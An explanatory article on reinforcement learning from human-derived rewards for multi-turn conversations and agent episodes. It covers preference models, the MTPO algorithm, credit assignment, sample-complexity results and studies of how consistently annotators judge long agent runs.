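# Multi-turn and agentic reinforcement learning from human-derived rewards

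## From rating one reply to rewarding a whole episode

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After its first training on web text, it can do little more than continue a document plausibly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A large base model gave the name, then continued with scraps of unrelated web text. A model that had also gone through RLHF and related training answered in two sentences and stopped.

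Most work on RLHF for language models has dealt with single replies, where the model answers one request and that answer is judged on its own. Assistants now hold long conversations, and as agents they call tools (search engines, databases, code interpreters) over many steps to complete a task. To train them for this, developers have to reward an episode, which is one complete conversation or task attempt.

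### The procedure for one reply

The starting point is a model that already follows instructions. It produces two replies, $y$ and $y'$, to the same request $x$, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model whose last layer now outputs a single number, the score $r(y)$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

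$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers $y$. A lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma(r(y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the collected pairs, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the score of every reply to one request changes no prediction. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a score of 2 on one request is better than a score of 1 on another.

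A formula that yields probabilities suits the data because people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the contractors who ranked replies agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies per prompt on some 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs.

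In the last step the model becomes a policy, that is, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, and training pushes it towards replies with high scores. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over replies the policy produces, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used $\beta = 0.05$ in most runs. At that value, a reply that is a hundred times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy loses about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates people's judgments and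 is unreliable on text unlike the replies they compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives that reason and adds that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

Three algorithms are common for this step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same situation. PPO estimates that average with a second network, the value function, and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far at once. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and computes each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.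 Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, substitutes $\beta \log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ for $r(y)$ in the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, so it needs no separate reward model or fresh samples.

### How the method narrowed

RLHF was used to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents before it was applied to single replies from language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which behaviour was better. They fitted the same Bradley–Terry formula, but scored each clip by summing the rewards for its steps, so the reward model had to infer a reward for each step from judgements of whole clips. With about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time,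 they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which people can recognise far more easily than they can demonstrate them or write a scoring rule for them.

Choosing the length of the clips involved a trade-off that also arises when people compare conversations. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, or full records of an episode. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. But single frames did much worse than clips on the robot tasks, and longer clips were more informative per clip, though less so per frame. On the game Q*bert, agents trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, and the team suspected that short clips of the game were confusing to judge.

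From 2019 on, researchers applied the method to text, first to stylistic continuation and summaries and then to instructions in general, and the episode became shorter. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a "bandit environment" (a bandit is a decision problem with one choice and no later steps) that presents a prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends. This suited the data reasonably well, since only 8.4% of the customer prompts in the reward-model data fell under "chat", against 45.6% under text generation. But OpenAI said in its announcement of ChatGPT, which Lambert quotes, that it had used the same methods for a conversational product, with slight differences in data collection.

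A single-reply method can partly handle chat. The prompt may contain ten earlier messages, and the rater compares two candidates for the eleventh. The conversation never continues past that message in training, so nobody finds out what it would have led to.

### The conversation as a decision process

The standard description of a problem in which actions have an aftermath is the Markov decision process. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, set it out for language models, and it has four main parts:

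- the state $s_t$, which is the situation at step $t$;
- the action $a_t$, which the policy draws from $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$;
- the transition $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of each next state after that action;
- the horizon $T$, which is the number of steps before the episode ends.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, a condition that is easier to meet when the state includes the whole transcript so far. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is then a product of choices by the policy and responses from outside:

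$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\cdot\underbrace{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)}_{\text{first step}}\cdot\underbrace{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)}_{\text{second step}}\cdots\underbrace{\pi(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})\, p(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})}_{\text{last step}}$$

where $\rho(s_0)$ is the probability of the opening request. Set $T = 1$ and the single-reply problem comes back. The KL penalty carries over without trouble. Lang and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies over whole trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at the states along the way. The transition terms are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the penalty falls only on what the model wrote.

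The single-reply and multi-turn problems are easy to confuse because even a single reply is a sequence. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes PPO this way, with each token as an action and the prompt plus the unfinished reply as the state. Each action adds one token to the state, and no outside text is added. In the multi-turn problem, an action is a whole message or tool call, and outside text arrives between actions. A turn is one action and the response it receives.

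In a chat, the state is the transcript, the action is the model's message, and the transition is the user's reply. For example, a tenant might ask for help getting a deposit back, and the model might ask when they moved out. The tenant could then give a date, complain about the landlord, or close the window without answering. The transcript may not show whether the tenant wants the money or mainly wants to know if the landlord acted legally. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, therefore adds a hidden state that covers the user's goals and the progress of the task, and treats the user's next message as a random draw that depends on that state.

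Suppose a customer asks an airline's booking agent to move their flight to Friday. The state is the request plus every call the agent has made and every result it has received. A query for Friday's flights is an action, and the list of seats or the error message is the transition. Some actions also change the booking system. Once the agent has cancelled the old ticket, for example, later queries return different results. Such agents usually work in a loop of reasoning, action and observation. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that since 2024 researchers have increasingly moved from training models to imitate recorded tool use to reinforcement learning on the results.

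A trajectory mixes text the model generated with text from other sources, and developers have to train the model only on its own text. *CriticSearch* (2025), which trains a search agent, computes the gradient only on the tokens the model generated (its reasoning, queries and final answer) and masks the text returned by the search engine. In a chat, the user's messages need the same masking, or the model would also learn to write the user's lines.

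### What a longer horizon changes

When an episode has more than one step, the model's actions affect its later inputs, the reward comes late, and the model interacts with a person or system it doesn't control.

Fixed data is of limited use for training and testing because a model's replies affect the inputs it receives next. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, in which the transcript is prepared in advance, from interactive tasks, in which the next input depends on the model's reply. MT-Bench, a widely used test of 80 two-turn dialogues, is largely static. Training on logs of old conversations has the same weakness, because the logs contain users' answers to an earlier model's questions but not to questions that only the new policy would ask.

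When reward comes late, it is hard to judge the value of a single message. Lang and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a bad move on its own but may be good as part of a bargaining strategy. In a more everyday example, they note that answering a question directly is normally right, but when the request lacks a necessary detail, it may be better to ask for it. A rater who sees only that one message cannot tell how the user would have responded or how much better the eventual answer would have been. This is the argument for preferences over whole conversations. The drawback is that one verdict at the end must be divided among many turns, which is the problem of credit assignment.

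A developer can sample a model's replies as often as needed, but not a person's. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each training question, and no customer will start the same conversation afresh 64 times. Much multi-turn training therefore relies on user simulators, which are models that write the user's side. Tools are easier to copy than users, but a real payment or a sent email cannot be taken back, so an agent in training needs a sandbox where its mistakes are harmless.

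### Human-derived reward and automatic checks

The formalism doesn't specify where the reward comes from. The most direct source is a rater who scores or compares episodes, but training uses far more episodes than raters can read. Christiano and colleagues called human feedback "prohibitively expensive" as a direct reward for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and their agents received feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score the remaining episodes. An AI judge, a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare episodes, needs no preference data of its own, but its verdicts can stand in for human judgement only to the extent that someone has checked them against people's. In the best-known check, the MT-Bench study, strong models agreed with human evaluators more than 80%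 of the time, as Li and colleagues report. Those dialogues had only two turns each, so the result is weak evidence about how well AI judges assess a trajectory of fifty tool calls.

Users' behaviour is another source of reward, and it doesn't require asking them for a rating. They rephrase a request, accept or undo an edit, give up halfway or come back the next day. This behaviour is plentiful and comes from the people the system is meant to serve, but it reflects many things besides satisfaction, such as habit, haste and politeness.

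An automatic check is a program that decides success without human judgement. It may run a unit test on code, match a maths answer against the known solution, or compare the final state of a database with the correct one. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning models. A learned reward model can also give scores that do not originate in human preferences. One of the reward models in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, learned from labels that a correctness rule had produced.

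When an automatic check is adequate, there is little reason to pay for human judgement, since a program is cheap, consistent and available for every episode. In many multi-turn tasks, though, automatic checks are inadequate because an episode can pass them and still serve the user badly. In tutoring, a correct final answer may only mean that the tutor gave it away. In health advice, nobody knows at the end of the conversation whether the advice worked. In emotional support, writing help, and any consultation where users work out what they want as they go, a program has no fixed target to check against.

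Automatic checks can often verify only part of an agent task. A test suite can show that a code change works, but not whether it is the change the code's owner wanted. A database comparison will pass a rebooked ticket even if the agent asked the customer for the same booking number three times.

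## Comparing whole conversations instead of single replies

When no program can decide whether an episode succeeded, developers need human raters and must first decide what the raters will judge. With turn-level feedback, the rater judges one reply without seeing how the conversation continues. In a comparison from a shared point, the conversation splits at one message, each branch runs to its end, and the rater compares the branches. With a trajectory-level preference, the rater compares two complete episodes that began from the same request but may have little else in common.

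Feedback is usually given on single turns, and Lambert writes that raters normally judge only the reply to the final prompt of a conversation. Some projects collect a preference at every turn and continue from the reply the rater chose, then unroll the conversation into one training example per turn. Even then, the rejected reply never gets a continuation. This method also requires the conversation to continue in real time, which is hardly practical unless the person who writes the prompts also rates the replies, and that person may favour replies that agree with what they wrote.

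The focus on the last reply also affects reward models. *MUSIC* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of standard preference datasets. A reward model trained on pairs of conversations that differ only in their final turn learns little about judging a whole conversation. *MUSIC* adds pairs that differ over several turns. With these added, the reward model's choices between multi-turn conversations matched those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, more often.

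If two conversations are identical up to a certain reply, any later difference between them comes from that reply or from chance. But this comparison requires running the conversation twice from the middle, which in practice requires a simulated user. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions this requirement as a drawback of REFUEL, a training method that needs a pair of continuations from each state.

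Trajectory-level preferences need only two finished episodes, and they can compare strategies that diverge from the first message. But annotators have to read both episodes in full, which takes time. *Iterative Policy Optimization* describes pairwise preferences over long conversations as often impractical to collect, and *MUSIC* describes human labelling at the scale reward models need as prohibitively expensive.

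### An ambiguous request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for train times to Newport, and several towns have that name. Suppose also that the episode ends well 60% of the time if the assistant picks a town and answers at once, and 95% of the time if it first asks which Newport the user means.

A rater who sees only the first replies compares a timetable with a question, and may well choose the timetable because it looks like finished work.

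Now suppose that raters compare whole episodes, drawn independently, and judge them by how they end. Asking ends well while answering ends badly in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%. In the other 59%, both episodes end the same way, and if raters split those ties evenly, asking wins 0.38 + 0.59/2 = 67.5% of comparisons. The preference now favors asking, the more successful choice, but by less than the gap in success rates. With ties split evenly, the win rate is always one half plus half the difference in success rates, so a 35-point lead becomes 17.5 points above chance. The same formula holds for branches from a shared point, even if their results are correlated because both involve the same user.

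In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) studied a similar case with short factual questions. They suspected that assistants rarely ask for clarification because raters, who see only one turn, prefer "complete but presumptuous answers". In their alternative, double-turn preferences, the user answers the clarifying question and the model replies again before the rater decides whether the request was met.

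To produce such labels, they used datasets in which several annotators had answered the same question, sometimes with different readings of it. For each distinct answer, they simulated a user who wanted it. A trained simulator wrote each user's response to the clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and a program checked whether that answer exactly matched the one the user wanted. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and a direct answer's score was the share it satisfied immediately. Ties went to the direct answer so that the model would not learn to ask needless questions.

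Zhang and colleagues trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 1,960 questions, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. Compared with training on standard single-turn preferences, the double-turn labels, which were based on one further exchange, raised F1 by 4–5%. (F1 combines the share of returned answers that were right with the share of expected answers that the model returned.) The double-turn labels also improved accuracy by 3% in a separate test of whether the model could tell when to ask and when to answer. Simulated users supplied the labels, so the experiment is not evidence about human raters and does not confirm the suspicion that people favour presumptuous answers.

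### A policy preferred to every other

In Lang and colleagues' model, the policy runs two episodes from the same request, and a rater compares their final states, $s_T$ and $s'_T$. In a chat, the final state contains the whole transcript, so the rater compares whole conversations. The preference model $P(s_T \succ s'_T)$ is the probability that the rater picks $s_T$. Averaging it over the episodes that two policies produce gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that an episode from $\pi$ is preferred to one from $\pi'$.

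The aim is then a policy that does as well as possible against its most dangerous rival:

$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Because the game is symmetric, both players can use the same policy at equilibrium, and no other policy beats it more than half the time.

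This definition uses no scores, so it does not need the Bradley–Terry formula. That formula gives each episode a score, which ranks all episodes in a single order, but people's preferences may be circular. Suppose raters choose story-based lessons over exercises 60% of the time, exercises over lectures 60% of the time, and lectures over stories 60% of the time. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. The equilibrium still exists. It is a tutor that picks each style a third of the time, which wins half its comparisons against any one style. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, cite experiments from 1969 in which human choices were intransitive in this way. They study the same aim under an older name, the von Neumann winner.

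Dropping the scores discards information about how much better one episode is than another, because the equilibrium depends only on how often a policy wins. In another invented case, a cautious agent always scores 0, while a bold one scores 3 in 60% of episodes and −10 in the rest, depending on how users react. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they pick the bold agent's episode about 57% of the time, although its average score is −2.2. Training towards the equilibrium would therefore select the bold agent, while training to maximise the average score would select the cautious one. According to Wang and colleagues, the two aims coincide if scores govern the preferences and the environment is deterministic, but users do not behave deterministically. For an agent that can delete files or spend money, the average score seems to me the safer target, provided that developers can estimate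 it.

Wang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot identify the policy with the best average if raters always pick the better episode. Such raters' choices show that a good ending beats a middling one and that a middling one beats a bad one, but not whether a guaranteed middling ending is better than an even chance of good or bad. Developers can infer the size of a gap only from how often raters disagree about it, and only if they know the formula that connects the gap to the disagreement.

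### Learning from a verdict at the end

A training algorithm has to turn a preference between finished episodes into a value for each turn. The standard tool is the Q-function, which gives the expected final reward after a certain action in a certain situation if the current policy then carries on. Lang and colleagues replace the reward with the chance of winning the comparison:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(s_T \succ \pi') - \beta\sum_{u=t}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s_u]\;\Big|\;s_t,a_t\Big]$$

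The first term is the probability that the finished episode beats one from the rival policy $\pi'$. The second is the usual KL penalty, summed over the remaining turns. The policy $\pi$ continues from the current state, but the rival always starts from the opening request. A turn is therefore valued against all the conversations the rival could have produced, including those that would never have reached this state.

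In the Newport example, suppose the rival always answers at once. A good ending beats it with probability 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7, and a bad ending with probability 0.4/2 = 0.2. Leaving out the penalty, these final win probabilities give the first message a Q-value of 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.675 if it asks and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 if it answers.

Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), the algorithm that Lang and colleagues propose, uses the current policy as its own rival. After iteration $k$ it sets

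$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta_k}\;\cdot\;\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_k}\;\cdot\;e^{\,\eta_k Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,a)}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Each factor does a separate job:

- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta_k}$ pulls the new policy back towards the reference policy.
- $\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_k}$ keeps it close to the current policy, so that one update cannot change it too much.
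- $e^{\eta_k Q}$ raises the probability of actions that tend to end in a win over the current policy, relative to actions that do not.

The symbol $\propto$ means that the products are rescaled to add up to one. The proof uses $\eta_k = 2/(\beta(k+2))$, so the exponent on the reference policy is $2/(k+2)$, which falls from $2/3$ at the first iteration to $0.02$ at the ninety-eighth.

The process settles at the policy $\pi^\star(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q/\beta}$, which depends heavily on $\beta$. In the Newport example, $Q$ is 0.175 higher for asking than for answering, whatever the rival does. Suppose the reference policy asks 10% of the time and later turns add no penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the final policy asks only 39% of the time, even though asking is better. With $\beta = 0.01$, it asks almost always. Lang and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.0025 to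 0.1.

Their convergence theorem puts a limit on the distance between the policy and the equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_k)\;\le\;\frac{32\,T\,Q_{\max}^2}{\beta^2(k+1)}$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $Q_{\max}$ bounds the size of the Q-values. The distance goes to zero as $k$ grows, and it does so for the latest policy itself, whereas many results about games hold only for an average of all past policies. But the theorem assumes a finite table of states and actions, exact Q-values in every state at every iteration, and an exact preference model. The equilibrium in question includes the penalty, so it is the equilibrium of a game that rewards staying near the reference policy. And the bound is loose. With ten turns, $\beta = 0.01$ and $Q_{\max} = 1$, it is still about 64 after 50,000 iterations, while another result in the same paper puts the distance at the outset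 at no more than 50. The theorem is a reason to think that the update points in the right direction. It can't tell a developer how long to train.

The version for language models replaces the exact quantities with learned ones. For each request, the current policy produces two episodes, and a preference model, trained beforehand on a fixed set of labelled pairs, estimates which is better. As in PPO, a value function then helps estimate an advantage for each turn. A variant called MTPO-τ plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Lang and colleagues suspect that this helps because a nearly deterministic policy produces two similar episodes, and comparing them provides little training signal.

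They also built a multi-turn version of ordinary RLHF. It uses the same optimisation, but a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the final state, and that score stays fixed while the policy changes.

### Two tests with a language model as the rater

The main test is Education Dialogue, in which a teacher tries to explain a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student. The student has a preferred way of learning, such as hands-on activities, which the teacher doesn't know at first. If the lesson is taught another way, the student may grow rude or anxious. Lang and colleagues prompted Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, to write such conversations, and fine-tuned two smaller T5 models on them, one as the teacher and one as the student. They then trained only the teacher with reinforcement learning.

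Gemini Ultra also supplied the preferences. Its instructions were to consider whether the student understood, whether the teacher presented the material clearly and enthusiastically, and whether the student felt free to ask questions and disagree. A teacher could therefore win the comparison by running a more pleasant lesson, even if the student learned no more.

For comparison, Lang and colleagues trained teachers on single turns in two ways. In the single-turn-reward baseline, Gemini Ultra saw the conversation so far and two candidate replies, and judged which reply would lead to the better interaction. In single-turn-value, the conversation was continued to its end from each reply before the judgement, so the comparison was between two conversations that were identical up to those replies.

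Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 conversations per pairing. Here, "single-turn RLHF" means the single-turn-reward version, and "supervised" means the teacher before any reinforcement learning.

| Winner and loser | 770M-parameter teacher | 3B-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| MTPO-τ over supervised | 91.4% | 95.9% |
| MTPO-τ over single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |
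| Multi-turn RLHF over single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |

The 95.1% may be a misprint for 93.1%, because the original table gives single-turn RLHF 6.9% of the wins in the same pairing, but the difference is too small to matter here. A bigger problem is that this figure combines two changes, a longer horizon and a different algorithm. The last row shows more clearly what whole-conversation labels add, since both teachers in it learned from a reward model. The benefit there is large for the 3B teacher and small for the 770M one.

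A second set of comparisons included single-turn-value, with a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, as the judge and three training runs per method. Running both branches to the end was no better than asking the judge to guess. RLHF on single-turn-value had a 48.5% win rate against RLHF on single-turn-reward. I had expected the shared-point labels to do clearly better, and Lang and colleagues suggest two reasons why they did not. The continuations came from the policy as it was before training, so the labels became outdated as the policy changed, and a comparison within one conversation cannot show that a different opening would have been better. Multi-turn RLHF did beat RLHF on single-turn-value, with a 59.2% win rate, but the standard deviation over runs was 5.3 points. The case for whole episodes over shared-point comparisons is thus weaker than it might appear from the table above, at least for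 labels that developers collect only once.

The other test, Car Dealer, has a true reward to check against. A dealer model negotiates with a customer model, and the reward is the sale price, which another model extracts from the transcript. Lang and colleagues turned prices into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula and hid the prices from the learner. Trained on a fixed set of these preferences, multi-turn RLHF reached an average price of 53.2 and MTPO reached 58.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the prices reached 58.4. MTPO therefore did about as well as reinforcement learning on prices, even though each preference contains less information than a price.

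RLHF's last place is odd because preferences in this test followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Lang and colleagues think that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model. But MTPO did worse with exact preferences (57.1) than with a learned model of them (58.6), so I would not draw strong conclusions from gaps of a point or two.

Neither experiment used human judges. In Education Dialogue, one language model wrote the original conversations, labelled the training pairs and gave the final evaluations, and Lang and colleagues say the goal was to match that model's preferences. The results show that an algorithm can learn preferences about whole conversations from a consistent judge, but leave open whether people can supply those preferences. People take longer and make more mistakes when judging long transcripts.

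Later work has not closed this gap. *MUSIC* also used a language model as the standard of comparison. *InterMT* (2025) provides human preferences over multi-turn conversations that mix text and images, and describes preference data for multi-turn dialogue as underexplored. None of the experiments described here ran a direct test, which would train one policy on human judgments of whole episodes and another on human judgments of single turns, then have other people compare the two policies.

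### What one verdict per episode leaves out

A choice between two episodes gives at most one bit of information, however long the episodes are, and usually much less. In the Newport example, a rater's choice favours the better strategy 67.5% of the time, so each choice gives about 0.09 bits about which strategy is better. Even with only one decision in question, a developer would need roughly 60 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Much of the noise comes from forcing raters to choose between episodes that ended equally well. If raters could declare a tie, about a third as many pairs would give the same precision.

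Bias can also decide ties, and the most likely bias is about length, because whole episodes differ in length far more than single replies do. Asking a question adds an exchange. If raters broke every tie in favour of the shorter conversation, the one with the question would win only 38% of comparisons, and training would teach the assistant not to ask. If they always favoured the longer one, the conversation with the question would win 97%, and an assistant might learn to ask whether or not it needed to. I know of no measurement of how strong this bias is for whole conversations, and the tables from Education Dialogue contain win rates but no lengths. A developer can check for it by counting how often the longer episode wins among pairs in which both succeeded or both failed.

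A single judgment between two conversations also leaves the problem of credit assignment. Two twelve-turn episodes may differ in every message, and training penalizes a good early question if the assistant later misreads a timetable and loses the comparison. These errors average out with enough data, and theorists have worked out how much is needed.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that every turn has a hidden reward between 0 and 1 and that the learner sees only one noisy total per episode, in a fixed dataset. Their algorithm searches for per-turn rewards whose sums match the totals, and it is deliberately pessimistic about actions that the data rarely cover. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's total reward it needs on the order of

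$$n \approx \frac{T^4\, C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy takes some action in some situation more often than the data do. Doubling the number of turns multiplies the requirement by 16, or by 4 if the tolerated error grows along with the maximum score. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $T$, even with two possible actions and an environment that holds no surprises. Compared with labels on every turn, the single label costs one extra factor of $T$.

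According to Ren and Xie, labels on outcomes are harder to learn from than labels on steps, but only by a polynomial factor. This moderate gap fits an earlier, more optimistic result. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows that a learner can convert episode totals into per-step rewards, with an added error that depends on how well the data cover the relevant actions. The conversion also works for Bradley–Terry preferences between trajectories. The paper disputes the common belief that outcome labels are inherently harder to learn from.

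Ren and Xie get the same main rate for preferences as for totals, up to constants that depend on the preference model. Such constants can be large. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the bound on the number of human comparisons grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope of the function $\sigma$ over all possible score gaps. If ten turns can each earn a point, the gap between two episodes may reach 10, where the slope of the logistic curve is about 0.000045 and its inverse square is nearly 500 million. This is a worst case, but close comparisons are generally more useful, because when one episode is far better, every rater picks it and the answers carry almost no information about how much better it is.

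Wang and colleagues also describe a procedure that asks people fewer questions. It keeps every reward function that is consistent with the answers so far. When those functions agree on a new episode's score, the learner uses that score without asking anyone. When they disagree, raters compare the episode repeatedly with one fixed reference episode. The number of questions then depends on how complicated the reward function is, not on the number of training episodes. Wang and colleagues show that ranking several episodes at once could reduce the number further, but they doubt that this reduction is real because it assumes that one person can repeatedly rank copies of the same two items and give an independent answer each time.

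All of these estimates for learning per-turn rewards assume that the value of an episode is a sum over its turns, which is often false. For example, an agent that asks twice for the same booking number has made a mistake, though neither request is a fault on its own. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows for this by scoring features of the whole trajectory, which need not split into per-turn parts. The best policy may then depend on the full history. The learner runs two policies per round and receives one bit of feedback, and its average shortfall per round still shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. However, someone has to specify the right features in advance.

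Without such a structure, learning can become infeasible. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^T$ episodes when an episode succeeds only if all $T$ steps are right. An example is a combination lock with $T$ two-position dials. Random attempts try both positions of every dial equally often, so the data cover each single action well, but only one attempt in $2^T$ opens the lock and all the others look the same. The chance is one in 1,024 with ten dials and about one in a billion with thirty. Many agent tasks resemble the lock more than the sum. Human raters can provide more information than pass or fail by preferring the failed attempt that got further, but to do so they have to judge the steps within the episode.

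## Why people find long agent episodes hard to judge

How well raters judge a long episode depends on whether they are asked if it succeeded, which of two episodes is better, or where a failed episode went wrong. In the studies so far, people mostly agree on whether an agent succeeded but often disagree about where it went wrong. Preference training requires comparisons between two episodes, and almost nobody has published figures on how often raters agree when comparing long agent episodes.

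### Agreement depends on the question

In three studies from 2026, people judged each agent episode as a whole. In one of them, *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act safely over long sequences of tool calls. Two internal annotators with backgrounds in agent safety read the full records of 216 episodes, using a written criterion for each. They labelled every episode safe, unsafe or technically failed, without seeing each other's labels or an AI judge's verdict.

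For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues had nine graduate students label 931 episodes in which agents operated Android phones. Two to four students marked each episode as a success or a failure. They could play back a video, step through the screenshots, and read the agent's actions and reasoning.

In *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students in AI judged episodes of agents using desktop computers. They read the task, the scoring rules, every action and the screenshots, then marked each rubric item as pass or fail. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the episodes.

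For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 annotators, all master's or doctoral students in computer science, looked for the root cause of failed episodes that averaged 156 steps. The root cause was the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. The annotators also named the responsible role, usually one agent in a team. They had the task, the complete numbered history, the result from the benchmark's own evaluator, and summaries of the activity written by a language model.

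| Question | Study | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, unsafe or technical failure? | Chen and colleagues | 97.2% | ≈ 0.94 |
| Did the phone task succeed? | Wang and colleagues | 88.4% | ≈ 0.77 |
| Was the desktop task fully completed? | Hu and colleagues | 89.2–98.6% | 0.77–0.88 |
| Which role was responsible? | Zhang and colleagues | 66.1% | – |
| Which step was the root cause? | Zhang and colleagues | 40.3% | – |

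Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. If raters agree on a share $p_o$ of cases and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters when one label dominates, because two raters who call nearly every episode a failure will agree almost all the time, even if they cannot recognise a success. The two values marked ≈ are rough estimates based on how common each label was, because those papers report only raw agreement.

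The desktop figures for two of the three agents may be mislabelled, because the reported agreement between humans is identical, after rounding, to the agreement between humans and an AI judge elsewhere in the same paper. The third agent's figures, 98.6% agreement and a κ of 0.86, do not have this problem.

The agreement rates of 88.4% on success and 40.3% on the root-cause step also can't be compared fairly without adjusting for chance. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on success, but less than 1% of the time on one step out of 150. If all raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 88.4% agreement on a yes-or-no question implies that each rater is right about 94% of the time. If two mistaken raters also never pick the same wrong step, 40.3% agreement implies that each is right about 63% of the time ($\sqrt{0.403} \approx 0.63$). Under these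 assumptions, more than a third of single root-cause labels point to the wrong step.

Few of these disagreements were small. Among the 310 pairs of annotations that Zhang and colleagues compared, 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart, and only 31 of the 185 pairs that disagreed were within five steps of each other. The median gap was zero when both annotators blamed the same role and 42 steps when they blamed different roles. Annotators who chose distant steps therefore most likely had different explanations of the failure.

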